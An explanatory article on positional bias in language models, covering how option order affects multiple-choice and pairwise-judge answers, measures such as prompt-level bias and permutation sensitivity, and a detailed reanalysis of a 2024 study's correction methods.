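# Does Positional Bias in Language Models Depend on the Prompt, and How Can It Be Measured?

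## What is positional bias, and what would it mean for it to depend on the prompt?

Positional bias is a language model's tendency to favour an item in its prompt because of the item's position, regardless of its content. A model with this bias may pick the first of four answers to an exam question, and pick the first again when the answers are in a different order. Researchers have found the effect in multiple-choice tests, comparisons between two texts, and long prompts with many documents. A harder question is whether a model's bias is constant or changes from one prompt to the next.

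### How a model picks an option

Given a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. To test the model on a multiple-choice question, a user lists the options with labels and ends the text where a label should follow. In an example from *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), the prompt contains the statement that corn is yellow, a question about what colour corn is, and the options "A. yellow", "B. grey", "C. blue" and "D. pink", and it ends just before the answer. The model's answer is whichever of the four letters has the highest probability as the next token.

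Before this labelled format caught on, researchers mostly scored the text of each option in a separate run and took the most likely one. Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, argued against that practice because a correct answer can be improbable English, such as a line from *Macbeth*, and because the labelled format needs only one run instead of one per option. But the labelled format also requires the model to match each label to the text beside it, and a preference for a label or its position can affect the answer.

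Some probability falls on tokens that are not labels, so the label probabilities are usually rescaled to sum to 1. If the model gives 0.60 to "A", 0.20 to "B", 0.08 to "C", 0.02 to "D" and 0.10 to everything else, dividing each label's probability by 0.90 gives 0.67, 0.22, 0.09 and 0.02. *Teacher-Student Training for Debiasing* (Liusie, Fathullah and Gales, 2024) uses these rescaled probabilities and applies the same procedure to prompts that ask which of two texts is better. One of its prompts shows an article with two summaries and asks which is more coherent, Summary A or Summary B. The label with the higher probability is taken as the model's answer.

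All this assumes white-box access, which means being able to read the model's output probabilities. Many commercial models offer only black-box access, where the user sees just the text of the answer. A researcher can still estimate the probabilities by sending the same prompt many times and counting how often each answer appears. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, sampled 100 answers from OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo because its output probabilities were not available.

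### Why the order should not matter

The options in a prompt have to be listed in some order, and K options have K! possible orderings (K factorial, or K × (K − 1) × … × 1). Two options have 2 orderings, three have 6, four have 24, and five have 120. Except when an option refers to others by label, as "both A and B" does, the ordering carries no information about which option is right. If the question asks what colour corn is, "yellow" is correct whether it is option A or option D. Liusie and colleagues therefore require an answer to have the same probability under any two orderings, so "yellow" should be as probable at D as at A.

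People's answers generally meet this standard, as Robinson and colleagues note, but those of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, did not. Given the options pizza, lollipop and French beans in that order, it put the highest probability on "A", meaning pizza. With French beans first and pizza last, it still put the highest probability on "A", which now meant French beans. *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2023) reports a similar switch by the later GPT-4, whose answer to a commonsense question changed from "hen house" to "outside of bedroom window" when the options were rearranged.

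Models that judge which of two texts is better have the same weakness. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports a test of three judge models on 1,120 pairs of answers, with each pair shown in both orders. Swapping the order failed to reverse the verdict in 76.2% of cases for Llama3-8B-Instruct, 44.4% for Qwen-3-4B-Instruct-2507 and 25.3% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite. If the judge must name a winner, this means it picked the same position both times, which is how *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) defines an inconsistent pair. The percentages don't show which position the judge picked, or whether it was the same position from one pair to the next.

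### Places, documents and letters

Primacy means favouring the first item, and recency means favouring the last. A model can also favour a position in between. Zheng and colleagues took 1,000 questions from MMLU, a large exam-style benchmark, with 250 right answers at each of the four letters, so an unbiased model would pick each letter about equally often. Llama-30B, an open model from Meta, picked A 34.6% of the time, B 27.3%, C 22.3% and D 15.8%, which looks like primacy. Gpt-3.5-turbo favoured the third option, picking A 22.5% of the time, B 25.6%, C 32.3% and D 19.6%.

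Positional bias also refers to a different problem. When a long prompt contains, for example, twenty search results and a question, the model has to use the document that contains the answer rather than choose among the documents, and it may do this less well when that document is in certain positions. *Lost in the Middle* (2023) reported that performance is often lowest when the relevant information is in the middle. Primacy and recency then operate together, much as people best recall the start and end of a list. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in a later paper also called *Lost in the Middle*, reproduced this U-shaped curve by training small models from scratch on two memory tasks. A task that required recall of the whole input produced primacy, and one that favoured the latest items produced recency. However, *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) summarises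 work in which the shape of the curve varies with the model, prompt length and task.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, test both listed options and documents and describe how the two settings differ. Options are generally short and close to the question, while the documents in their tests are long, independent of each other and come before the question. Researchers can measure a preference for a position directly from the label probabilities when options are listed, but with documents they usually have only an accuracy score for each position of the correct document.

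When options are listed, the first is nearly always labelled A, so a model that keeps choosing it may favour either the first position or the letter. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that the letter might matter because "A" may appear more often in English text than "D". That study moved the right answer to each letter in turn and found that some models were less likely to choose D, but letter and position changed together, so the test could not separate their effects. Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, treat labels and ordering as separate components of a prompt, and replace the letters with identical dashes.

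In 2023, Zheng and colleagues tried to separate bias toward an option's position from bias toward its letter. In one test they scrambled the letters, so that B might come first, and in another they removed them. They measured how much a model's accuracy varied between questions with the right answer at A, B, C and D. For gpt-3.5-turbo on MMLU, the standard deviation was 5.5 points with ordinary letters, 5.1 with scrambled letters and 1.0 with none. Most of that model's apparent position bias was therefore a bias toward letters. The comparison is imperfect because a model without letters has to write out its chosen option. Also, llama-30B and falcon-40B kept a pronounced bias without letters. In an ordinary prompt A always comes first, so the two biases can't be distinguished, and the "position" that Liusie and colleagues measure includes both.

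### One lean, or one for each prompt

The simplest account of a model that prefers certain positions is that its bias is the same for every prompt, like a bathroom scale that reads two kilos heavy for everyone. If so, anyone who measures the bias on some prompts can remove it from all the others. Zheng and colleagues propose a correction that works this way. They estimate the bias on a small share of the test questions, such as 5%, average the estimates into what they call a global prior, and divide it out of the model's probabilities on the rest. They justified this by noting that a given model's preferences looked moderately similar across subject areas.

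*BayesJudge* (2026) makes a similar assumption and gives each judge model a single number for its positional bias, with negative values meaning that it prefers the second text. The values are −2.35 for Claude-Haiku-4.5, −0.57 for GPT-4o-mini and −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The assumption seems reasonable for Claude-Haiku-4.5, at least for the direction of the bias. Of the 908 comparisons in which the order affected its verdict, it chose the second text in both orders in 794 and the first text in both orders in one. The other 113 fit neither pattern.

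On the rival account, each prompt has its own positional bias. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka conjectured an early version of this: when a model is unsure between its top two or three options, position decides between them, and the favored position depends on the question. Liusie and colleagues write of the positional bias "caused by the specific input prompt". In earlier work cited by *DIAL* (2026), sensitivity to order varied with the judge, the task and the difficulty of the comparison, which also suggests that the bias depends on the prompt. Even the equations of Zheng and colleagues allow for this, since they compute a separate prior for each sampled question. They then average these priors, which avoids extra runs on the remaining questions.

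The accounts are easy to confuse because a fixed preference for a position can have unequal effects. Zheng and colleagues treat the probability of an answer as proportional to the model's preference for its position multiplied by the model's belief in its content. Suppose there are two options, and the preference always multiplies the odds of the first by 1.5. If the model believes equally in both, the first position gets a probability of 0.60 in either order. If the model's belief in one option is 99%, the first position gets 0.993 when that option comes first and 0.015 when it comes second, an average of 0.504. That average is close to the 0.5 expected with no bias, even though the preference has not changed.

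So a fixed lean is compatible with a bias that only changes in size between prompts, but it is much harder to reconcile with one that changes direction. Under the multiplying rule, a fixed lean towards the first place can never make the second place come out ahead on a question over both orders.

### How two strong biases can average to none

A bias that changes sides is also easy to miss. Imagine two questions, each with an option a and an option b, and a model that gives the first position these probabilities:

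| | First position's probability when a is first | First position's probability when b is first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Question 2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Both questions | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

If a model ignored order, the probability it gave the first position would average 0.5 over the two orders of each question. For example, if option a got 0.6 wherever it appeared, the first position would get 0.6 in one order and 0.4 in the other. The model in the table instead picks whichever option comes first on question 1 and whichever comes second on question 2. The first position still averages 0.5 over both questions, so a researcher who saw only that average would call the model unbiased.

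The content does count for something here. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) gives a rule for separating it from the place: a preference for a text travels with the text when it changes slots, while a preference for a slot stays behind. Half the sum of the two scores is therefore the slot's share, and half the difference is the content's. Measured from 0.5, the scores on question 1 are +0.4 and +0.2, which makes +0.3 for the first slot and +0.1 for option a. On question 2 they are −0.2 and −0.4, which makes −0.3 for the first slot and, again, +0.1 for option a. The model mildly prefers a both times, and the place overrides it both times. (The paper applies the rule to verdicts on a five-step scale and warns that simple addition can mislead near the ends of the scale. Probabilities close to 0 or 1 call for the same caution.)

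Accuracy would not reveal the changed answers either. Suppose that a is the right answer to both questions, and the model gets only question 1 right when a is listed first and only question 2 right when b is listed first. It scores 50% in both runs, although both answers have changed. For this reason, Khan and L (2026), in *Maya a1*, report the share of changed answers alongside average accuracy. They tested Laya, a small model that scores options without generating text, and found that its answers to 25.8% of 951 questions changed under at least one reordering.

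A single correction for the whole dataset would not help with the two invented questions, because the two positions are already equal on average and the correction would leave every probability unchanged. Experiments are needed to find out whether biases cancel in this way across real prompts, and detecting it requires measuring bias separately for each prompt.

The danger for a benchmark is that its average score can stay steady even when a different ordering would change individual answers. In other uses, a model may judge each case only once, in one ordering, and an opposite bias in another case does not correct that verdict. These uses include ranking chatbot responses and triaging documents, which *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) lists among the uses for LLM judges. They also include software that turns a decision into a list of options, a format that Nowak and colleagues think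 fits many real decisions.

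## How is the bias of a single prompt measured?

To measure the positional bias of one prompt, a researcher runs it with its options in every possible order and averages the probability the model gives each position. Liusie and colleagues described this method in March 2024, along with a second method, which measures how much the model's answer changes with the order. Neither method requires knowing the right answer.

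### From orderings to a positional distribution

One of their example questions asks what the author of a passage wants to be: a doctor, a model, a teacher or a reporter. With these four options, the procedure has four steps:

1. Write out all 24 orderings of the options. The passage, the question and the labels A to D stay the same, and only the text beside each label changes.
2. Run the model once on each ordering and read the probability of each label as the next token.
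3. Rescale the four probabilities so that they add up to 1 within each ordering.
4. For each label, average the 24 rescaled probabilities.

The four averages form the positional distribution. If p(k | σ) is the rescaled probability of the label in position k when the options are in ordering σ, then the positional distribution q is

q(k) = (1 / K!) × Σ p(k | σ), summed over all K! orderings σ.

Steps 1 to 3 produce a grid of 24 rows and 4 columns, and a researcher can average it in two ways. Averaging each column gives the positional distribution. Averaging the probability of one answer, such as "a teacher", over all 24 rows, whichever column it appears in, gives that answer's average probability over all orderings. Liusie and colleagues use these answer averages to correct the model's decision, a method known as permutation averaging or permutation debiasing.

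### Why averaging removes the content

If "a teacher" is in third place, the other three options can fill the remaining places in 3! = 6 ways, so it comes third in 6 of the 24 orderings. The same is true of each other place. In general, with K options, each option is in each position in (K − 1)! of the K! orderings.

Now suppose that the model ignores order and gives each answer a the same probability, p(a), wherever it appears. Position k then receives p(a) in (K − 1)! orderings for every answer a. Since the answers' probabilities add up to 1, its average is

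q(k) = (K − 1)! × [p(a₁) + … + p(a_K)] / K! = (K − 1)! / K! = 1 / K.

An answer's popularity raises or lowers the average of every position by the same amount, so if some position's average differs from 1/K, the model must have responded to the order of the answers.

The argument works for any set of orderings that puts each answer in each position equally often, not just the full set of K! orderings. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) applies it to judges that choose a score from a list, using a set of orderings in which every score appears exactly twice in each position. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) proves that without this balance, a model that always picks the same answer can appear to favour a position only because that answer was there more often. The cyclic orderings, the K rotations of a list, are balanced and require far fewer model runs than the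 full set, but they leave out most of the ways options can be neighbours.

### Turning the distribution into a number

Prompt-level bias is the distance between the positional distribution and a uniform one. Liusie and colleagues write the formula for any measure of distance. With total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences, it becomes

prompt-level bias = ½ × Σ |q(k) − 1/K|, summed over the K positions.

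If the four averages are 0.40, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.20, their differences from 0.25 are 0.15, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05. These add up to 0.30, and the bias is half of that, 0.15. This is the amount of probability that would have to move away from A to make the positions equal. The bias is 0 when the averages are equal. It reaches its maximum of 1 − 1/K, or 0.75 with four options, when the model puts all its probability on the same position in every ordering.

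The measured bias of a prompt can depend on whether a researcher uses the model's probabilities or only its top choices. Ok and colleagues asked Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct, a small open model from Microsoft, what type of energy a radiator gives off, with the options heat, light, solar and electrical. The model answered A in all four rotations of the options, which gives the maximum bias of 0.75 if only top choices are counted. But in the three rotations where A was wrong, the model gave A probabilities of only 0.56, 0.56 and 0.68, and gave the rest to the right answer.

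Some authors omit the factor of ½, and this doubles every value. Liusie and colleagues seem to omit it when measuring bias, because they report values up to 0.56 for pairs of texts, and the halved distance from uniform cannot exceed 0.5 with two options.

A common alternative is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the logarithm of the ratio between two sets of probabilities. It has no upper limit, because the ratio grows without limit as one distribution's probability for an outcome approaches zero while the other's stays high. If an answer's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.01 when two options are swapped, the KL divergence is 4.5 in natural-log units. If it falls from 0.9999 to 0.0001, the divergence is 9.2, although the model's behaviour is practically the same. The total variation distance is 0.98 in the first case and just under 1 in the second. Liusie and colleagues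 chose total variation for permutation sensitivity because a few extreme prompts could dominate an average of KL divergences. The problem is smaller for prompt-level bias, because the KL divergence of a positional distribution from uniform can't exceed the logarithm of K.

### How much the answer changes

Permutation sensitivity compares the probabilities of the answers, wherever they stand, between two orderings σ and τ:

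permutation sensitivity = the average over pairs (σ, τ) of ½ × Σ |p(a | σ) − p(a | τ)|, summed over the K answers a.

With two options, the sensitivity is twice the prompt-level bias. Let u be the first position's probability when option a is first, and v its probability when option b is first. The first position's average probability is (u + v)/2, so the bias is ½ × |u + v − 1|. Option a has probability u in one ordering and 1 − v in the other, so the sensitivity is |u + v − 1|. In the first invented question of the previous section, u was 0.9 and v was 0.7, which gives a bias of 0.3 and a sensitivity of 0.6.

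With three or more options, the two measures can differ. The table below shows the picks of three hypothetical models, each of which puts all its probability on one option.

| Ordering | Steady model | First-place model | Mixed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| abc | a (1st) | a (1st) | a (1st) |
| acb | a (1st) | a (1st) | a (1st) |
| bac | a (2nd) | b (1st) | a (2nd) |
| bca | a (3rd) | b (1st) | c (2nd) |
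| cab | a (2nd) | c (1st) | b (3rd) |
| cba | a (3rd) | c (1st) | a (3rd) |
| **Prompt-level bias** | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| **Permutation sensitivity** | 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

The mixed model picks the first position when a leads the list, the second when b leads and the third when c leads. It picks each position twice across the six orderings, so its positional distribution is uniform and its bias is zero. But it answers a in four orderings, b in one and c in one, so order still affects its answer. The six orderings make 15 pairs, and the answers differ in 9 of them, which gives a sensitivity of 0.60. (The formula does not specify whether an ordering may be paired with itself. If it may, the sensitivity is 0.50.)

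Liusie and colleagues point out that positional bias requires permutation sensitivity, but a model can be sensitive to order without having positional bias. If both are measured with the halved distance, prompt-level bias can't exceed permutation sensitivity. A position's average probability can differ from 1/K only if answers gain or lose probability as they move, and some of these changes cancel in the average. A bias of 0.15 therefore means the sensitivity is at least 0.15 and may be much higher.

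The mixed model also shows a risk of using rotations alone. The orderings acb, cba and bac are the three rotations of one list, and the model answers a in all of them. A researcher who tried only those would conclude that order had no effect, even though the model gives three different answers across the rotations of abc.

### One prompt or a whole dataset

Most studies report one bias figure for many prompts, which researchers can compute in two ways. Averaging each prompt's distance from uniform gives the mean prompt-level bias. Dataset-level bias is the result of first averaging the positional distributions of all the prompts, then measuring the distance of that average from uniform.

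For the two invented questions in the previous section, the positional distributions were (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8). Each is 0.3 from uniform, so the mean prompt-level bias is 0.3. The two distributions average to (0.5, 0.5), so the dataset-level bias is 0. The dataset-level bias can never exceed the mean prompt-level bias, and the two are equal only if no position has a probability above 1/K on one prompt and below 1/K on another.

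Papers do not always make clear whether the bias they report is for a single prompt or a whole dataset. Liusie and colleagues define bias for a single prompt, but their results seem to be for whole datasets. On their scale, bias and sensitivity should be equal for every pair of texts, so their averages over many pairs should be equal too. But when Llama-7B, a small chat model from Meta, judged which of two summaries was more coherent, its reported bias was 0.09 and its sensitivity was 0.30. These could differ only if they averaged the distributions over prompts before taking the distance.

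Ok and colleagues make the same distinction for top choices. Their per-item statistics measure how unevenly each question's picks fall across the positions and then average the results, while their pooled statistics combine all the picks first. They also show that, in a balanced set of orderings, pooled unevenness comes only from questions whose answers change, because a question whose answer never changes contributes equally to every position. The pooled unevenness equals the share of questions whose answers change (the flip rate) multiplied by how unevenly those questions' combined picks fall across the positions.

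Suppose that one model changes its answer on 40% of questions, and the combined picks on those questions are 0.15 from uniform. Another changes its answer on only 10%, but the distance there is 0.60. The pooled bias is 0.06 for both. Ok and colleagues found a real case of this, in which Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on one benchmark and the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B on another had nearly the same pooled score from opposite combinations. (They used the standard deviation, but the multiplication also holds for total variation. For KL divergence it gives only an upper limit.)

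### Averaging logarithms instead

Prompt-level bias also depends on how confident the model is. In the previous section's example, a fixed preference of 1.5 to 1 for the first position moved the average much less when the model was nearly sure of one option.

Zheng and colleagues avoid this by averaging the logarithms of the probabilities over the orderings, then converting back and rescaling so that the results sum to 1. Taking logarithms turns the product of preference and belief into a sum. Each answer appears in each position equally often, so the model's beliefs about the answers add the same amount to every position, and rescaling removes that amount, leaving only the preference.

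If the model in that example would give one option a probability of 0.99 without positional bias, the first position has probabilities of 0.993 and 0.015 in the two orderings, and the second has 0.007 and 0.985. Averaging the logarithms of each position's probabilities and converting back gives 0.122 for the first position and 0.081 for the second. Rescaled to sum to 1, these are 0.60 and 0.40, the same as when the model has no preference between the options.

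Which average is right depends on how position and content combine. The *AnyJev Technical Report* (2026) shows that averaging logarithms is exact if an option's raw score, before its conversion to a probability, is the sum of a content term and a position term. *BayesBench* (2026) assumes instead that each position adds a fixed amount to the probability itself, in which case the ordinary average minus 1/K is exactly the amount added. This assumption must fail when a model is nearly certain, because a probability of 0.99 cannot increase by 0.10. A weakness of averaging logarithms is that probabilities close to zero have a very large influence on the result.

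The ordinary average better measures how much position affects a model's output. The logarithmic average is more useful for testing whether the model has a single fixed preference across many prompts, because it removes differences that come only from the model's confidence.

### Accuracy and other measures

Many studies measure positional bias through accuracy. Li and colleagues compute a model's accuracy with the right answer first in every question, then repeat this with it second, third and fourth. They measure bias as the best accuracy minus the worst. Zheng and colleagues ran the same kind of test earlier, in 2023. In their test, llama-30B scored 68.2% on MMLU with every right answer at A and 41.2% with every right answer at D, a gap of 27 points.

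An accuracy gap shows directly how much accuracy the model loses to the bias, and it also works for long documents, where there may be no label probabilities to average. But it requires an answer key, and studies usually report it only for a whole dataset, because one question in one ordering is either right or wrong. The gap also depends on which answer is correct. In an example from Ok and colleagues, a model sees four rotations of the options a, b, c and d and picks a, b, a and b. If a is correct, the model is right when a comes first or third and wrong when it comes second or fourth. If c is correct, the same picks are wrong in every rotation, so accuracy is zero at every position and there is no gap.

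Other measures don't need an answer key. *Quantifying and Mitigating Selection Bias in LLMs* (Guda, Francis and colleagues, 2025) computes the variance of each option's probability over all orderings and averages it over the options. Like permutation sensitivity, this average is zero only if the order has no effect on the probabilities. But variance squares the changes, so a shift of 0.1 counts a hundredth as much as a shift of 1, rather than a tenth. The mixed model in the table scores 0.17.

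Guda and colleagues contrast their measure with the fluctuation rate, the share of questions on which a model's top answer changes when the list of options is reversed. Measuring this rate takes only two runs per question, but the result can depend on the order in which the dataset lists the options. The mixed model answers a to both abc and its reverse, cba, so it would count as stable. If the dataset had listed the options as bac, whose reverse is cab, the answer would change from a to b and the same model would count as unstable.

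| Measure | What it uses | Answer key needed? | Result for one prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt-level bias | Average probability of each position | No | A number |
| Average of logarithms (Zheng and colleagues) | Average log-probability of each position | No | One number per position |
| Permutation sensitivity | Distance between answer probabilities in two orderings | No | A number |
| Variance (Guda and colleagues) | Spread of each option's probability over all orderings | No | A number |
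| Fluctuation rate | Top answer in one ordering and its reverse | No | Changed or not |
| Flip rate (Ok and colleagues) | Top answer in every ordering tested | No | Changed or not |
| Accuracy gap (Li and colleagues) | Accuracy with the right answer in each position | Yes | Usually none |

Only the first two measure a preference for particular positions on a single prompt. The next four measure whether or how much the answer changes, and a model that favours no position can still score high on any of them.

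### When only the text is visible

With black-box access, Liusie and colleagues estimate the averages from random draws. The researcher picks one of the K! orderings at random, asks the model for one answer, and repeats this many times. If a reply is not one of the labels, the researcher can discard it and ask again with the same ordering, which has the same effect as the rescaling in step 3. The share of draws in which the model chose "a teacher" approximates that answer's average probability over all orderings.

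Counting the same draws by position approximates the positional distribution. Each ordering has a 1/K! chance of being drawn, and the model then picks position k with probability p(k | σ), so the overall chance of recording position k is q(k). The researcher doesn't need to try every ordering, although with few draws, chance alone will make the positions look uneven. The model must sample its answers from its probabilities. If it is set to always return the most likely answer, the draws estimate how often each position is the most likely answer rather than its average probability.

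Permutation sensitivity is harder to estimate this way. If a model is evenly split between two answers in every ordering, its sensitivity is zero, but two draws from different orderings would still disagree half the time. To separate the effect of order from this randomness, a researcher needs repeated answers to the same ordering. Ok and colleagues made a minimal check on three closed models. They asked one ordering of each question twice and compared the rate of disagreement between those two answers to the rate between answers to different orderings.

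## Does the bias differ from one prompt to the next?

The bias differed from one prompt to the next in the main experiment on this question, which Liusie and colleagues published in March 2024. They corrected four models' answers in two ways, using either a single correction for a whole dataset or a separate one for each prompt. On multiple-choice questions, the separate corrections helped the models most sensitive to order much more than the single correction did. The models are now old, and some of the paper's figures conflict with each other.

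### The four conditions

Two of the models, FlanT5-3B and FlanT5-11B, come from Google and had extra training on more than 1,600 language tasks. The other two, Llama-7B and Llama-13B, are chat versions of Meta's Llama 2. The last number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

The multiple-choice questions all had four options and came from RACE++ (English comprehension questions for students in China), CosmosQA (reading comprehension that requires common sense) and ARC-Challenge (science exams). The models also judged which of two machine-written summaries from the SummEval collection was more coherent, consistent, fluent or relevant. Human ratings of the summaries determined the right answer.

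Liusie and colleagues scored every model under four conditions:

- Uncorrected: the model's answer to one ordering of the options.
- Prior matching: the same answer after reweighting the labels, with one set of weights for the whole dataset.
- Per-prompt prior matching: the same reweighting, with separate weights for each prompt, computed from all its orderings.
- Permutation averaging: the answer with the highest average probability over all orderings.

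Prior matching multiplies the probability of each label by a weight and rescales the results to sum to 1:

p′(k | σ) = w(k) × p(k | σ) / Σ w(j) × p(j | σ), with the sum over all K positions j.

The weights are the same for every ordering. For a dataset, the researcher looks for weights that give each position an average probability of 1/K over all questions. For a single prompt, the average is only over that prompt's orderings.

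Liusie, Manakul and Gales (2023), in *Mitigating Word Bias in Zero-shot Prompt-based Classifiers*, had developed the method for a different bias. A model that labels film reviews "good" or "bad" may favour one of these words whatever the review says. They chose weights that gave each class the same average probability over a set of texts, which doesn't require knowing the right answers. They state that weights exist that make these averages exactly equal. On SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the method raised the average accuracy of a smaller FlanT5 model from 45.2% to 78.5%. Weights chosen using the right answers reached 79.4%.

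In the two invented questions from the first section, the first position averaged a probability of 0.8 on question 1 and 0.2 on question 2. Prior matching changes nothing because these opposite biases cancel out across the two questions. Per-prompt prior matching gives the first position a weight of 0.22 on question 1 and 4.58 on question 2, with the second position's weight fixed at 1. Option a then has a probability of 0.66 on both questions, in both orders. Permutation averaging also chooses a on both questions, with a probability of 0.60.

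The experiment tests whether a model has the same positional bias on every prompt. If the bias multiplies each position's probability by a factor that stays the same across prompts, one set of weights would correct it on all of them. Each answer would then have the same probability in every ordering, and the model would make the same decisions as under permutation averaging. Therefore, if the weights are accurate, any sensitivity to order that remains after prior matching is evidence against a fixed bias of this kind.

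### What one correction leaves behind

The table shows accuracy in percent, with permutation sensitivity in brackets. Permutation averaging always has a sensitivity of zero because it gives one answer for all orderings.

| Model and task | Uncorrected | Prior matching | Per-prompt prior matching | Permutation averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B, RACE++ | 61.2 (0.67) | 61.9 (0.58) | 66.7 (0.35) | 68.3 (0) |
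| Llama-7B, CosmosQA | 62.1 (0.65) | 64.0 (0.57) | 67.6 (0.41) | 72.0 (0) |
| Llama-7B, ARC-Challenge | 58.5 (0.67) | 58.5 (0.63) | 62.3 (0.40) | 64.3 (0) |
| Llama-13B, RACE++ | 71.3 (0.43) | 71.8 (0.39) | 73.3 (0.25) | 74.6 (0) |
| Llama-13B, CosmosQA | 68.1 (0.51) | 68.7 (0.45) | 70.9 (0.35) | 75.0 (0) |
| Llama-13B, ARC-Challenge | 68.8 (0.47) | 69.0 (0.46) | 70.3 (0.31) | 70.6 (0) |
| FlanT5-11B, RACE++ | 88.8 (0.10) | 88.3 (0.11) | 88.8 (0.06) | 88.9 (0) |
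| FlanT5-11B, summary coherence | 61.6 (0.42) | 67.2 (0.16) | 67.8 (0.13) | 68.9 (0) |
| Llama-7B, summary coherence | 62.8 (0.30) | 62.5 (0.29) | 63.7 (0.19) | 64.8 (0) |

On RACE++, permutation averaging raises Llama-7B's accuracy by 7.1 points. Prior matching raises it by 0.7 points, about 10% of that gain, and per-prompt prior matching raises it by 5.5 points, about 77%. Across all six Llama results on multiple-choice questions, prior matching achieves between 0 and 19% of the gain from permutation averaging, and per-prompt prior matching achieves between 41% and 83%.

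Liusie and colleagues conclude that a positional bias can exist for particular contexts, and that this bias accounts for much of the accuracy models lose to ordering. They describe per-prompt prior matching as performing close to permutation averaging. This is fair for RACE++, but on CosmosQA the method recovers only 56% of the gain from permutation averaging for Llama-7B and 41% for Llama-13B. The appendix reports another exception on ReClor, a set of logical reasoning questions, where Llama-13B scored 50.2% with prior matching, 50.0% with per-prompt prior matching and 53.2% with permutation averaging. The paper gives no error bars for these accuracies, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

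FlanT5-11B showed the opposite result when comparing summaries. For coherence, prior matching gained 5.6 of the 7.3 available points, or 77%, and reduced sensitivity from 0.42 to 0.16. Separate weights for each prompt added only 0.6 points. Most of the bias on this task was therefore common to all the prompts, and one correction could remove it.

The same model, FlanT5, had almost no bias on RACE++. Liusie and colleagues suggest that it learned to ignore the order of exam options because its extra training included multiple-choice exams, and that this did not carry over to judging summaries. If so, even a model's typical bias depends on the kind of task, and a correction estimated on one task may be wrong for another.

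### Leans that cancel

An appendix to the paper gives both the positional bias and the sensitivity, so we can check whether prompts lean in opposite directions. The previous section explained why the reported bias seems to be dataset-level, and why bias and sensitivity should be equal for any single pair of texts on the paper's scale. The sensitivity in the table below is therefore the average size of the lean, and the bias is what remains after opposite leans cancel. Liusie and colleagues do not draw this conclusion.

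| Judging summaries for | Llama-7B: bias | Llama-7B: sensitivity | FlanT5-11B: bias | FlanT5-11B: sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Consistency | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Fluency | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Relevance | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.39 | 0.39 |

When FlanT5-11B judged coherence, the average lean and the net lean were equal, so practically every pair leaned the same way. For Llama-7B, the average lean was 0.30 but the net lean was only 0.09, which means that about 65% of the total lean favoured one position (0.195) and 35% favoured the other (0.105). A single correction could do little about leans in opposite directions, and prior matching reduced the average lean only from 0.30 to 0.29.

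This is stronger evidence than the accuracy results, because a fixed bias that multiplies probabilities would always favour the same position. If this reading of the appendix is right, the position Llama-7B favoured depended on which two summaries it was comparing.

The criterion mattered too. When the question was about relevance instead of coherence, about 97% of Llama-7B's total lean went one way. The summaries came from the same collection and the question differed by little more than an adjective. (The appendix does not show which position the model favoured in each case.)

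The same calculation doesn't work for multiple-choice questions, because a prompt with four options can have high sensitivity and no positional bias. But the multiple-choice results are consistent with leans that vary from one prompt to the next. In the appendix, prior matching reduced Llama-7B's bias on RACE++ from 0.32 to 0.02, but sensitivity was still 0.59 afterwards.

### Problems with the figures

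Some of the Llama results in the appendix differ from those in the main text. Llama-7B's four accuracies on RACE++ are 61.2, 61.9, 66.7 and 68.3 in the main text, and 58.1, 59.9, 64.6 and 66.0 in the appendix. On CosmosQA, its uncorrected accuracy is 62.1 in the main text and 52.2 in the appendix, while Llama-13B's is 68.1 and 63.4. The paper doesn't explain the differences. The main result for RACE++ still holds with the appendix figures, since prior matching recovers 23% of the possible gain and per-prompt prior matching recovers 82%. For Llama-13B on CosmosQA, however, the shares become 25% and 35%, so the advantage of separate weights is much smaller.

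The dataset-wide weights were also imperfect. Exact weights would leave no dataset-level bias on the questions used to find them, but prior matching raised FlanT5-3B's bias on RACE++ from 0.01 to 0.05. It also left a bias of 0.14 when FlanT5-11B judged the coherence of replies in TopicalChat, a set of dialogues. Liusie and colleagues may have found the weights on different questions from those they tested, which could explain these results. Inaccurate weights can't explain much of the result for Llama-7B on RACE++, because prior matching removed almost all of the dataset-level bias there.

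A more serious problem concerns per-prompt prior matching on pairs of summaries. With two options, exact matching has to remove all the sensitivity. Let u′ be the first position's probability after reweighting when option a is first, and v′ its probability when b is first. The weights make the two positions equal on average, so

(u′ + v′) / 2 = ½, and therefore 1 − v′ = u′.

Option a has probability u′ when it is first and 1 − v′ when it is second. These are equal, so the order no longer has any effect.

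Reweighting must also make the same decisions as permutation averaging. If u and v are the probabilities before reweighting, permutation averaging gives option a (u + 1 − v) / 2, which is above ½ exactly when u is greater than v. Reweighting multiplies the odds of the first position by the same number in both orders, so it can't change which probability is larger. Since u′ and v′ add up to 1, u′ is also above ½ exactly when u is greater than v.

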